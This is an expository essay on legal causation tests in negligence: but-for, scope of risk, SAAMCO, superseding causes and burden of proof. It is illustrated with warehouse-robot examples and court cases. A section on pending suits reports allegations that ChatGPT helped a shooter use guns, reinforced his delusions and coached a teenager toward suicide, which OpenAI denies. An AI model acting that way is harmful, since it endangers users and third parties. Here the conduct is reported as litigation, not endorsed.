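The but-for test fails in cases of coincidence, even when everyone agrees on the baseline. In 1899 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court heard the case of a motorman who was injured when a chestnut tree fell on his streetcar during a violent windstorm in the borough of Sugar Notch. The jury found the borough negligent for leaving the tree standing. The borough argued that he had been driving well over its limit of 8 miles an hour, and that his speed had put him under the tree as it fell.

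In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, Justice Fell called this argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical". He considered it "the merest chance" that the motorman's speed had brought him to the tree as it fell. A slower car could also have been under the tree, and a faster one might have got past it. Fell thought the answer might have been different if the tree had already been lying across the track, because the speed could then have made it impossible to stop in time.

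The scope-of-risk test explains the result well, although the opinion does not state it and the person speeding was the claimant, not the defendant. A borough limits the speed of streetcars because fast ones are hard to stop and hit people harder, not because trees might fall on them. The borough also argued that the speed had made the motorman's injuries worse. Fell answered that a jury could not separate the extra injury from the rest. A simulation might now be able to separate them, and the extra injury would be much closer to the kind of harm a speed limit is meant to prevent.

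A similar accident could happen in a warehouse. A robot enters an aisle at 8 km/h, where the limit is 6. Eighteen seconds later it has gone 40 metres and is directly under a lamp when the lamp's bracket gives way. The lamp bounces off the robot's load and hits a worker beside the aisle. At 6 km/h, the robot would have gone only 30 metres, and the lamp would have landed on bare floor. The speeding is therefore a but-for cause of the injury. But the injury is outside the scope of the risk, because the warehouse set the limit to prevent collisions.

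A program could exclude the lamp without knowing the reason for the speed limit. Stapleton defines a coincidence as a harm that the general type of careless conduct involved does not make more likely. A metre-long robot spends 0.6 seconds under each lamp at 6 km/h and 0.45 seconds at 8 km/h, so a lamp that is equally likely to fall at any moment is slightly less likely to hit a speeding robot on any one trip.

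### The mountaineer's knee

Comparing probabilities does not help when careless conduct makes a harm more likely for reasons unrelated to the carelessness. The best-known example comes from Lord Hoffmann's speech in *South Australia Asset Management Corp v York Montague* (*SAAMCO*, 1996), an English case about property valuers. A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee before a difficult climb. The doctor examines it carelessly and says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on the expedition, which he would otherwise have cancelled, and suffers an injury that is foreseeable on a mountain but has nothing to do with his knee.

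In *Keeping Negligence Simple*, Nolan and Plunkett suppose that a doctor carelessly advises a man with a bad knee that he can go climbing, and an avalanche injures him on the climb. He would have been safe at home if the doctor had done the job properly, and the advice made an avalanche injury more likely. But the advice was careless because his knee might give way, so the doctor is not liable for the avalanche injury.

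English courts usually describe this limit as the scope of the defendant's duty. They have also developed a calculation for it, called the *SAAMCO* counterfactual, in which they ask what the loss would have been if the defendant's information had been correct. In a causal model, this requires a second re-run:

- **But-for test:** change the advice to "unfit" and leave the knee as it was. The mountaineer stays at home and is unhurt.
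- ***SAAMCO* counterfactual:** keep the advice and make the knee fit. The mountaineer climbs, and the avalanche still hits him.

The injury depends on the advice but not on the advice being wrong, so it is out of scope. If the injury had happened because the knee gave way, it would not have occurred in either re-run.

In *Meadows v Khan* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied the same idea to a family doctor. Ms Meadows wanted to know whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe she did not. She later had a son with haemophilia and severe autism, two unrelated conditions. With correct advice, she would have had the pregnancy tested and ended it. According to Nolan and Plunkett, the extra cost of raising the boy was about £1.4 million for the haemophilia and a further £7.6 million for the autism.

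The trial judge used the but-for test and awarded both sums. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed only the first. If Ms Meadows had not been a carrier, as the doctor led her to believe, her son would still have been born with autism.

| Case | Would the harm have been avoided without the breach? | Did the breach make such a harm more likely? | Is it within the scope of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
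| Speeding robot can't stop and hits a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp falls as the speeding robot passes | Yes | No | No |
| Avalanche hits the mountaineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can of nitroglycerin cuts a toe | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | No |

The *SAAMCO* counterfactual would suit a program because it replaces a judgment about purpose with another run of the model, but it works only when the breach is giving false information. An engineer could use it for a robot that wrongly reports an aisle as dry, but not for one that speeds, because speeding gives no information that could have been true. The Supreme Court called the calculation useful in some circumstances but not all.

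To apply the test, judges may have to identify the purpose of the advice. The majority in *Meadows* asked what risk the advice "was intended and was reasonably understood to address." That can be hard even for a single piece of professional advice. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, auditors had wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method which smoothed out swings in the value of certain financial contracts. When the error was discovered, the society closed the contracts early at a large loss. Two lower courts held that the loss fell outside the auditors' responsibility, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

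Brick Court Chambers' *Scope of duty revisited* (2021) reports that the same seven justices heard both appeals and that the majority set out six questions for analysing any negligence claim. Lords Burrows and Leggatt criticized the scheme. Nolan and Plunkett also think it needlessly complicated, because they consider the underlying principle simple and *Meadows* an easy case.

### A list of risks for each rule

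An engineer could write the test into a specification by attaching a list of risks to each rule, as in these two entries:

| Rule | Reason | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drive no faster than 6 km/h | A faster robot needs more room to stop and hits harder | A robot runs into a person; a robot's load falls on someone as it brakes or turns |
| Leave no crate in a walkway | People may not see it, or may have to walk around it | Someone trips over the crate; a vehicle hits someone walking around it |

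Let K(r) be the list of kinds of harm for rule r. A breach of r is then responsible for a harm h if two conditions hold:

1. Without the breach, h would not have happened.
2. h matches at least one kind in K(r).

The falling lamp meets the first condition but not the second. The engineer has to supply the reason for each rule, the kinds of harm, and a procedure for matching an actual event to a kind. The procedure is probably the hardest to supply. The kinds have to include how the harm comes about, because with a list of injuries such as "fracture" or "head injury", the lamp would meet the second condition too.

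Too much detail causes the opposite problem. Suppose the speeding robot can't stop in time, crashes into a rack, and knocks a box from it onto a worker. No robot ran into her, and the box was not part of a robot's load, so her injury matches neither kind for the speed limit. Yet this is surely the sort of accident the limit was meant to prevent. A judge could include it by looking at the reason in the middle column, but a program could do so only if the engineer had turned that reason into something it could check.

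One way to do that is to list an intermediate event, such as "the robot fails to stop before an obstacle". The program then re-runs the accident at 8 km/h but supposes that the robot stopped in time. If the harm disappears, it came about through the listed event. The injury from the box disappears in this re-run, but the lamp still falls on the robot because there was no obstacle to stop for. This gives the right answer in both cases, provided the model has a variable for stopping in time.

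### Two American courts

American courts haven't always treated the scope-of-risk test as a rival to foreseeability. The US Supreme Court mentions them side by side as ways of explaining proximate cause in a passage from *Paroline v. United States* (2014) that appears in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*. Iowa's Supreme Court, however, adopted the Restatement's version of the test in Justice Hecht's opinion in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). In that case, a couple had taken apart a trampoline and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road. A driver swerved to avoid it, and his car rolled in the ditch.

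The trial judge dismissed the claim, thinking that the wind moving the trampoline onto the road was "simply not a foreseeable result" of leaving it in the yard (Sloven 2015, *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?*). The Iowa Supreme Court reversed. Hecht wrote that a jury could find that injury to a motorist was among the risks that made the couple's conduct careless, because the couple should have known that strong winds occur in Iowa in September and could carry the pieces that short distance. The court had adopted a new test but still needed foreseeability to decide which risks came within it.

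Justice Cady agreed with the result but objected that nobody yet knew how the trampoline had been lying. The accident might be within the risk if wind could get underneath the trampoline, but might well be outside it if the trampoline had been flat on the ground.

The Colorado Supreme Court was more cautious in Justice Hood's opinion in *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023). On St. Patrick's Day in 2014, a drunk passenger argued with a Denver cab driver about a $6.50 fare and began punching him. Jose Garcia, who was waiting for another cab, came to help the driver. Within about four minutes, the passenger had punched Garcia, taken the cab and run him over with it. A jury found the company negligent for not installing protective devices, assigned it 45% of the fault and awarded Garcia $1,605,000.

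An appeals court accepted that the punches were within the risk but ruled that the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon were not. The state's Supreme Court reinstated the verdict. It saw a single attack that had escalated, and held that the harm had to be foreseeable but the precise way it happened did not. The courts agreed on the facts and largely on the law, but differed on whether to describe the event as "an assault on a rescuer" or "an assault on a rescuer with a stolen cab".

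The Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected the Restatement's provision on rescuers, which also limits liability by risk, because it found the provision consistent with Colorado's foreseeability test. It helped Garcia that the company had identified much of the relevant risk before the attack. Its safety manual warned drivers about irate and homicidal passengers, and its general manager acknowledged that a stolen cab could injure pedestrians.

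### Routes, remoteness and reasons

Moore prefers the scope-of-risk test to foreseeability but objects that the test leaves out freakish causal routes, remoteness and a victim's existing weakness, all of which courts care about. A program that used the list above would have the same three gaps.

Suppose a speeding robot clips a rack, and the racks topple into one another until the sixth pushes a parked robot into a worker. The injury matches the list, which includes "A robot runs into a person". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts do not impose liability when the route to a harm is freakish. The lists could add limits on the route, but *Garcia* suggests that courts differ about how strange a route has to be to rule out liability.

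The entry also says that a cause's contribution can fade over time and distance. A worker hit by a speeding robot might be left with a stiff knee that, ten years later, stops her getting out of another robot's way. Both collisions match the list. Stapleton's account has a reply to this objection, because it treats section 29 as a perimeter that excludes harms outside it without settling whether a harm inside it is too remote. An engineer could add a time limit to the specification, but the scope-of-risk test doesn't indicate how long it should be.

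A victim's existing weakness causes the opposite error. If the list for a minor hazard includes bruises but not death, a fragile victim's death falls outside it, but a court would impose liability under the thin-skull rule. The program should therefore check only the initial injury against the list, as with foreseeability.

Zipursky's more basic objection is that the Restatement never explains why the reasons for calling conduct careless should also limit what the careless person pays for. Judge Henry Friendly argued in *In re Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964) that if conduct carries a large risk of minor damage and a small risk of major damage of the same general sort, the risk of major damage makes the conduct worse and should not excuse it. Heidi Hurd and Moore add that it is fairer for the careless person to bear a loss than for the blameless victim to.

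Zipursky's own answer is that the wrong in negligence is carelessly injuring someone, not just acting carelessly. A claimant therefore has to show that the defendant should have taken more care to prevent this sort of injury. The mountaineer can't show that the doctor should have taken more care about avalanches. This is a good answer when two people are disputing compensation, but an engineer deciding what to change has a simpler reason to ignore the lamp. Robots that kept to the limit would be hit by falling lamps at least as often.

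Friendly's argument also creates a problem for anyone listing the risks that make speeding wrongful. Suppose the 6 km/h limit costs a warehouse $10,000 a year in lost time and prevents $12,000 of expected harm, $6,000 from collisions and $6,000 from falling loads. Together the two savings justify the limit, but neither would alone. If the list includes only risks that would be enough by themselves to make speeding wrongful, it will be empty.

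The list therefore has to include risks that merely counted towards the decision, which makes it hard to know where to stop. Stapleton asks whether one reason not to speed in a built-up area is that ambulance staff might treat an injured pedestrian badly, or that the pedestrian might infect one of them with HIV. Both risks are foreseeable and add something to the expected harm. Stapleton complains that section 29 gives no way to separate the risks that made conduct wrongful from what she calls "innocent" ones. She does suggest that a risk is clearly innocent if a reasonable person would have taken no greater precautions against it than the defendant did. But if we apply this test to one risk at a time, it also excludes the collisions and the falling loads.

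### Writing the reasons down in advance

Writing down the reasons in advance seems feasible for narrow rules, and engineers are in one respect better placed than judges to do it. When someone breaks a statute, a court can ask what harm the legislature meant to prevent, but Zipursky notes that judges have no such author to consult about the duties they have developed themselves. An engineer who sets a robot's speed limit presumably knows why and can record the reason at the time. Professional advisers already do something similar. Nolan and Plunkett observe that advisers can control the extent of their duty by making clear what their advice is for.

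The scope-of-risk test is much less suited to the engineer's original rule, "do not cause injury to a person". The only kind of harm on that rule's list would be injury to a person, which the falling lamp causes. The test can narrow a rule about conduct, such as a speed limit, but not a rule that forbids the harm itself. To use the test, the engineer would have to replace the general rule with many specific ones, each with its own list.

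Any such list will be incomplete. An engineer might never imagine that a ventilation fan could blow a sheet of packaging under the wheels of a forklift. The judges in *Thompson* considered what an unsecured trampoline might do only after one had landed on a road. A program with a fixed list would classify every unlisted accident as outside the scope of the risk, even one that the rule's author would have wanted to prevent. It would be safer for the program to return "no match" and send the accident to a person, who could compare it with the recorded reason.

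A manufacturer liable only for the harms it has listed has a reason to list few, just as a manufacturer liable for the predictions it logs has a reason to log few. Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore write or approve the list before the robots start work.

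## Later acts and events that end responsibility

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway tank car had derailed in Louisville and spilled petrol into the street. A man named Duerr struck a match nearby, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he had meant to set the petrol on fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless but not if he had acted maliciously, even though the spill, the match and the explosion were the same either way.

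If someone had lit the match maliciously, that would have been a superseding cause, a later act or event that ends the earlier actor's responsibility for the harm. Whether a later act is a superseding cause matters only if the earlier act was a factual cause, as the spill was. A list of risks attached to the rule "do not spill petrol" would not distinguish the two versions, because both end in fire, which is what makes spilled petrol dangerous.

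### Hart and Honoré's account

Hart and Honoré gave the best-known explanation of these cases in their 1959 book. They were trying to describe how ordinary people use the word "cause", which they believed judges largely follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their account in three steps:

1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or perhaps a necessary element of a sufficient set.
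2. Among the many conditions that pass this test, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences count as causes. The rest are background conditions.
3. Such an act or coincidence causes the harm only if no other free act or abnormal coincidence comes between them.

In an ordinary house fire, the arsonist's match is the cause and the oxygen is background. But if a fire starts in a laboratory that is supposed to contain no oxygen, an oxygen leak could be the cause.

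The third step means the kinds of event that can start a causal chain can also end one. If Duerr struck the match to start a fire, his free act came after the spill, and the spill becomes a background condition like the oxygen. Lighting a cigar is also voluntary, but a man who doesn't realise there is petrol vapour around him is not making an informed choice to start a fire.

The same idea arguably explains why criminal law has separate rules for accomplices. A man who talks his friend into a murder has not himself killed anyone, because the friend's free choice comes between the persuasion and the death. Without those rules, he might escape conviction.

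The rule about coincidences has an exception that also depends on somebody's state of mind. A defendant can't rely on a coincidence that he used to cause the harm. If a warehouse manager knows that a lamp is about to fall and sends a robot under it so that the lamp will bounce onto a worker, the timing doesn't end the manager's responsibility.

### Seven conditions for a human act

In the encyclopedia's main example, a man plants a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, practically certain that the explosion will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger who comes across the bomb relights the fuse for the pleasure of watching an explosion, and the explosion kills the guard. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber did not legally cause the death. The same would be true if lightning had relit the fuse, since that would be an abnormal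 coincidence.

The encyclopedia lists seven conditions, drawn from decided cases, for a later human act to end responsibility. The table applies them to the stranger and to *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a woman who had been stabbed refused treatment on religious grounds and died.

| Condition on the later act | How to establish it | The stranger | The refusal in *Blaue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes after the defendant's act | From the trace | Met | Met |
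| It is causally significant | From the trace and a causal model | Met | Met, if treatment would have saved her |
| The defendant did not supply the motive | Finding about minds | Met | Probably met |
| It is highly culpable, usually intentional or reckless | Finding about minds | Depends on what he knew | Not met |
| The person's will controls the movement | Finding about minds | Met | Met, if a refusal counts as an act |
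| No threat, natural necessity or legal duty compels it | Partly from the trace, partly a finding about minds | Met | Met, unless religious duty counts |
| The person is responsible: not very young, insane or very drunk | Finding about minds, except for age | Met, if he was a sane and sober adult | Met |

If the stranger thought the bomb was a harmless firework when he relit it, he would lack the necessary culpability, and the bomber would remain responsible for the guard's death. A camera pointed at the prison wall would establish the order of events, and a model of the bomb would show that the relighting mattered, but the recording could be the same whether or not the stranger knew it was a bomb.

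In *Blaue* (1975), the Court of Appeal upheld the attacker's manslaughter conviction. The seven conditions support that result, because the woman did nothing wrong by refusing a blood transfusion. Hart and Honoré's shorter formula fits the result less well, since her refusal looks free, informed and voluntary. Arguing that her faith left her no real choice would imply that a great many other deliberate acts are not free either.

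The court avoided this problem by extending the thin-skull rule from bodies to beliefs. An attacker must take his victim as he finds her, including her religion. The rule covers conditions that existed before the attack, whereas a superseding cause has to come afterwards. The woman held her belief before the stabbing and refused the transfusion after it, so either rule could apply. A modeler faces the same choice. If the belief is part of the context and the refusal has no variable of its own, the model contains no intervening act between the stabbing and the death. If the refusal has a variable, it is a later human act to test against the seven conditions.

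### Interventions within the risk

A more modern view gives less weight to the character of the later act. The Restatement (Third) applies its scope-of-risk test to these cases too, so a later act or event ends the defendant's responsibility only if the resulting harm lay outside the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Some courts instead ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act or event.

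*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980) is a standard illustration. A contractor had put up only a flimsy barrier around a street excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, badly injuring a worker. New York's highest court held that a jury could find the contractor liable, because a car entering the site was the danger a proper barrier was meant to prevent. It didn't matter that nobody would have predicted a seizure.

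The older conditions give the same result in *Derdiarian*, because the driver was merely negligent. The two approaches differ about deliberate wrongdoing. Suppose a company lets anyone with a phone take control of its warehouse robots without a password, and a vandal drives one into a worker. The vandal's act meets all seven of the older conditions, so under them it would end the company's responsibility. On the modern view it doesn't, because stopping vandals is one of the main reasons for having passwords. Hart and Honoré dealt with such cases through a separate ground of liability, for giving other people the opportunity to do harm. This gives the sensible result, but it amounts to admitting that their account of causation doesn't explain it.

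The modern view has trouble with the relit fuse. The bomber foresaw that his bomb would kill the guard, and it did, so the harm matches the risk. Moore's objection about freakish causal routes applies here. The Model Penal Code's answer is an exception for results that are "too remote or accidental", but it leaves the judge or jury to decide which results qualify.

However, it isn't obvious that the bomber should escape responsibility. Even with the fuse out, he had left a live bomb where a stranger could find it, and part of the danger was what a stranger might do with it. Holding him responsible for harm caused by the lightning would be harder to justify.

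### Ranking what is normal

A program can't look for "abnormal coincidences" until somebody defines "abnormal". Halpern and Hitchcock offer a formal counterpart, a normality ranking of the kind Halpern used to stop verdicts from alternating. They rank complete settings of the model's variables by normality and exclude any alternative less normal than what actually happened.

In their example, a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. He would have been on time in ordinary traffic. He would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20. One simple way to rank the situations is to count the unusual things in each:

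| Situation | Unusual things | Home by 6:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at 5:30, bad traffic (actual) | 1 | No |
| Leaves at 5:30, ordinary traffic | 0 | Yes |
| Leaves at 5:20, bad traffic | 2 | Yes |

The ranking allows the alternative with a count of 0 and excludes the one with a count of 2. The traffic is therefore a cause of his lateness, but his leaving at 5:30 is not, even though both are but-for causes.

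This reproduces Hart and Honoré's distinction between causes and background conditions, but not their rule that a later cause cuts off an earlier one. Suppose that in *Watson* a careless act adds 1 to the count and a malicious act adds 2. If Duerr was malicious, the actual situation scores 3, removing the spill leaves 2, and removing the match leaves 1. The ranking allows both alternatives, so the spill is still a cause.

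In later work, Halpern and Hitchcock also compare the alternatives with each other, and they rank one cause above another if removing it leaves a more normal situation. The malicious match is then a better cause than the spill, as the Kentucky court would have wanted. But this result assumes that Duerr would have struck the match maliciously even with no petrol in the street. If he would have walked on instead, removing the spill leaves a situation with a score of 0, and the spill becomes the better cause.

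Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a modeler must justify the ranking as well as the variables and equations, and that "normal" can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, typical examples or statistics. These meanings can conflict. In a city where people often kick delivery robots, a kick may be statistically normal and still be a crime. If a kicked robot veers into a cyclist, the kick would be a cause under a moral ranking but could be part of the background under a statistical one. The modeler can't settle which ranking to use by collecting more data about kicks.

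### The chatbot suits

American courts now face these questions in suits over chatbots. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder, and PBS reported in May 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty. That month Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued Ikner and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. It also alleges that the system alerted nobody, although his conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people.

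OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged harm. The availability of the information bears on factual cause, because ChatGPT's answers made no difference if the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, from another suit over the shooting, alleges instead that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

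The but-for test may also give different results for different pieces of advice. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT taught Ikner to load and operate a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and he switched to a handgun. The shotgun lesson therefore looks like a weak candidate for a cause of Chabba's death. The alleged advice about the handgun, or about when the student union was busiest, is a stronger candidate.

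Even if Joshi can establish factual cause, the older doctrine is a serious obstacle, because a planned mass shooting is about as culpable as a later act can be. Her allegations support both sides on the doctrine's other conditions. She alleges that Ikner premeditated the attack to get national attention, which suggests a free and informed choice. But she also alleges that ChatGPT amplified his "delusional beliefs" and reinforced his fixation on a shooting. If so, he may not have been fully responsible, and his motive may not have been independent of the chatbot. The chat logs could show who first mentioned a shooting, but not whether he would have gone ahead without the conversations.

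On the modern view, a violent user can't be a superseding cause if OpenAI's carelessness was its failure to guard against violent users. Joshi's wording suits this argument, because describing Ikner's "unchecked use" of ChatGPT as the proximate cause makes his conduct part of the product's failure. The argument depends on OpenAI having had a duty to check such use, which the company disputes. In a 2026 motion to dismiss a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, the negligence claim could fail before anyone decides whether the shooting was a superseding cause.

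The dispute has since come to include free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The court appears not to have ruled on dismissal by early December 2026.

A court that does reach the question will have to decide what counts as normal for a chatbot. Any particular user is extraordinarily unlikely to commit a mass shooting, but with many millions of users, it is far less surprising that somebody will plan one.

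In other suits, the later act is the victim's own. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions that often concern the person's mental state. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI on 1 December.

In one of the best-known cases, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

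Those earlier thoughts are evidence that he might have died without the chatbot. But if the chatbot did contribute, they are also a pre-existing vulnerability, which by analogy with the thin-skull rule would not excuse the company. If the family proves the alleged coaching, it would be harder to treat his motive as independent. His age and state of mind would also matter.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and claimants in separate suits over the two deaths allege that ChatGPT contributed. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let the suit over his suicide proceed alongside a state suit over the killing. If Soelberg was too ill to be responsible for his acts, neither would meet the seventh condition. If he was responsible, there is a stronger case for calling the killing a superseding cause, because the law treats killing another person as far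 more culpable than suicide.

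## How courts reach a verdict that the tests leave open

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles had to answer a causal question that none of the legal tests could have settled. A 20-year-old woman, whom the lawyers called K.G.M., had sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors first found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram. The next question was, "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" They answered yes, and gave the same answer about YouTube.

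The question doesn't specify what Instagram would have been like without the negligence, which of K.G.M.'s troubles count as the harm, or how large a factor has to be before it is substantial. The parties also disagreed about the evidence. According to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued it was more like television than social media. Its data showed that she had watched Shorts, its feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average.

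Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Yuan (2026) put the total damages at $6 million and reported that the twelve jurors were split. They could still return a verdict, because nine votes are enough in a California civil trial.

The jurors didn't have to build a causal model and defend it. Court procedure has several steps that either narrow such a question or make a complete answer unnecessary:

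| Step | Gap | How the step closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Each side argues for its own account | Disputed model | The court considers only a few worked-out accounts |
| Burden of proof | Missing facts | One side loses if too much doubt remains |
| Judge's ruling that no reasonable jury could disagree | Vague test, in clear cases | The case never reaches the jury, or the judge sets its verdict aside |
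| Jury's answer | Vague test and disputed model, in close cases | Jurors answer yes or no without agreeing on a definition |
| Deference on appeal | Reasonable disagreement with the jury | The verdict stands if the evidence could support it |
| Final judgment | New evidence and new models | The parties can't reopen the dispute |

### Rival accounts and a burden of proof

In court, each side presents the account of the accident that suits it and attacks the other's, and the judge or jury chooses between them or combines parts of both. This is a much smaller problem than finding the best possible model of the accident, but a cause that neither side wants to discuss may never come up.

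The verdict form can also restrict the model. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required jurors to divide responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm between Meta and YouTube, with the shares adding up to 100%. The form had no line for her home life, so the jurors couldn't assign it any share of the responsibility, though they could perhaps allow for it when they set the damages.

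Courts use the burden of proof when nobody can establish the facts. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Weigand quotes Massachusetts decisions under which a claimant who meets this standard does not have to rule out every other possibility.

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The claimant wins if p is more than 1/2 and loses if it is exactly 1/2. A simple calculation shows why this might be a sensible threshold. Suppose that wrongly holding someone liable is an error of cost a, and wrongly rejecting a good claim is an error of cost b. Finding for the claimant has the lower expected cost when

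(1 − p)a < pb, which means p > a/(a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", a higher standard than the civil one, but they generally refuse to give it a number.

The speeding robot that hit a person 1.5 metres ahead shows how the rule works. At the speed limit, it would have reached her almost half a second later, and she might have used that time to step back. She wins if the chance that she would have done so is 60%, and loses if it is 40%. Over 100 such accidents at 60%, the court would find for all 100 claimants and be wrong in 40 cases. At 40%, it would reject all 100 claims and again be wrong in 40 cases.

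The rule therefore gives a definite answer in every case, but a predictable number of those answers are wrong. At 40%, all the mistakes favour the robot's owner, who would pay for none of the 40 injuries that the speeding caused.

A burden of proof is much less useful when people disagree about the model. A better camera in the aisle would not show whether the robot should have been driving at 5 km/h or 6. A court has to decide that as part of breach before anyone can estimate p.

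### What the judge keeps from the jury

Judges take some cases away from the jury because they think reasonable people could reach only one answer. In *Grimstad*, the appeal judges reversed the jury's verdict because they thought the evidence allowed only guesses about whether a buoy would have saved the drowning man. When a test is vague, a judge can apply this standard by finding that the case is well to one side of the line, without saying exactly where the line is.

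But judges can also decide the jury's questions by treating them as questions of duty. Cardi explains in *Purging Foreseeability* that duty is the only element of negligence that the judge decides in the first instance. The jury normally decides breach and proximate cause, and a judge may decide them only if no reasonable jury could disagree. Many courts, though, treat foreseeability as part of duty, so a judge can rule that the harm was unforeseeable without applying that deferential standard. Cardi reports that one law professor tells students that courts have stretched the word "foreseeability" so far that any other word would do as well.

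*Minnesota Negligence Law and the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Steenson, 2011) gives two examples. In *Foss v. Kincade*, a visiting child was injured while climbing a bookcase, and Minnesota's supreme court held that the homeowners had no duty because they could not have foreseen the injury. In *Lubbers v. Anderson*, about a snowmobile accident on a river, the court instead ruled out proximate cause. Whether a court treats the issue as duty or proximate cause affects who decides it and how much the judge must defer to a different view.

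The Restatement (Third) would stop judges from using foreseeability to deny a duty. According to its commentary, small changes in the facts can greatly change how much risk is foreseeable, so a jury should usually assess foreseeability case by case. Cardi expects the reform to change few results because judges would still dismiss weak claims, though they would have to admit that they were ruling on breach or proximate cause.

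### A yes or no without reasons

Jurors can agree on an answer without agreeing on the causal explanation. Suppose four jurors in K.G.M.'s case blamed only Instagram's endless scrolling, four blamed only its notifications, and four blamed only its failure to keep young children out. All twelve would answer yes, although only four would accept each explanation.

This helped K.G.M. because the form didn't require the jurors to name a feature. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), thinks social media companies have decent defences on causation because a claimant would struggle to show that one specific feature harmed her. He adds that this is a subtle argument to put to a jury, especially for unpopular defendants.

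Because the jurors gave no reasons, nobody can examine their causal model for errors. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that the companies asked the trial judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. The judge refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In July, Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta had appealed.

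An appeal court can correct a mistake of law, such as a wrong instruction to the jury. On questions of fact, it usually asks whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether the judges would have reached it themselves. Two juries could therefore give opposite answers on the same evidence, and an appeal court could properly uphold both.

Once the appeals are over, the judgment is final between the parties, with narrow exceptions such as fraud. If psychologists discovered in ten years that K.G.M.'s condition had some other origin, Meta could not normally get its money back. Halpern describes an endless series of models in which each added variable reverses the verdict. That series could not arise in court, because the parties have to stop adding variables when the evidence closes.

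The answer resolves only her claim. Her case was a "bellwether", a test case meant to help the parties in similar suits estimate what their claims are worth. Bansal reports that the same California proceeding includes more than 3,000 cases. Later test cases have ended in settlements, including one in November 2026 in which all four defendants settled with two teenagers before opening statements. Eric Goldman, another law professor, told Bansal that the point of these trials was a kind of statistical sampling, and that settlements leave the parties without the data they need. Many of the remaining claimants may be paid without any court deciding what caused their harm.

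### When the usual proof is impossible

The ordinary burden of proof can produce a result known to be wrong. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The chance was 50% for each hunter, so under the ordinary burden Summers would have lost against both, even though one of them had certainly injured him.

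The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters. Each had to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. The court kept the but-for test but resolved doubt against the careless hunters instead of the victim. It therefore held one man liable for an injury he had not caused, without being able to know which man that was.

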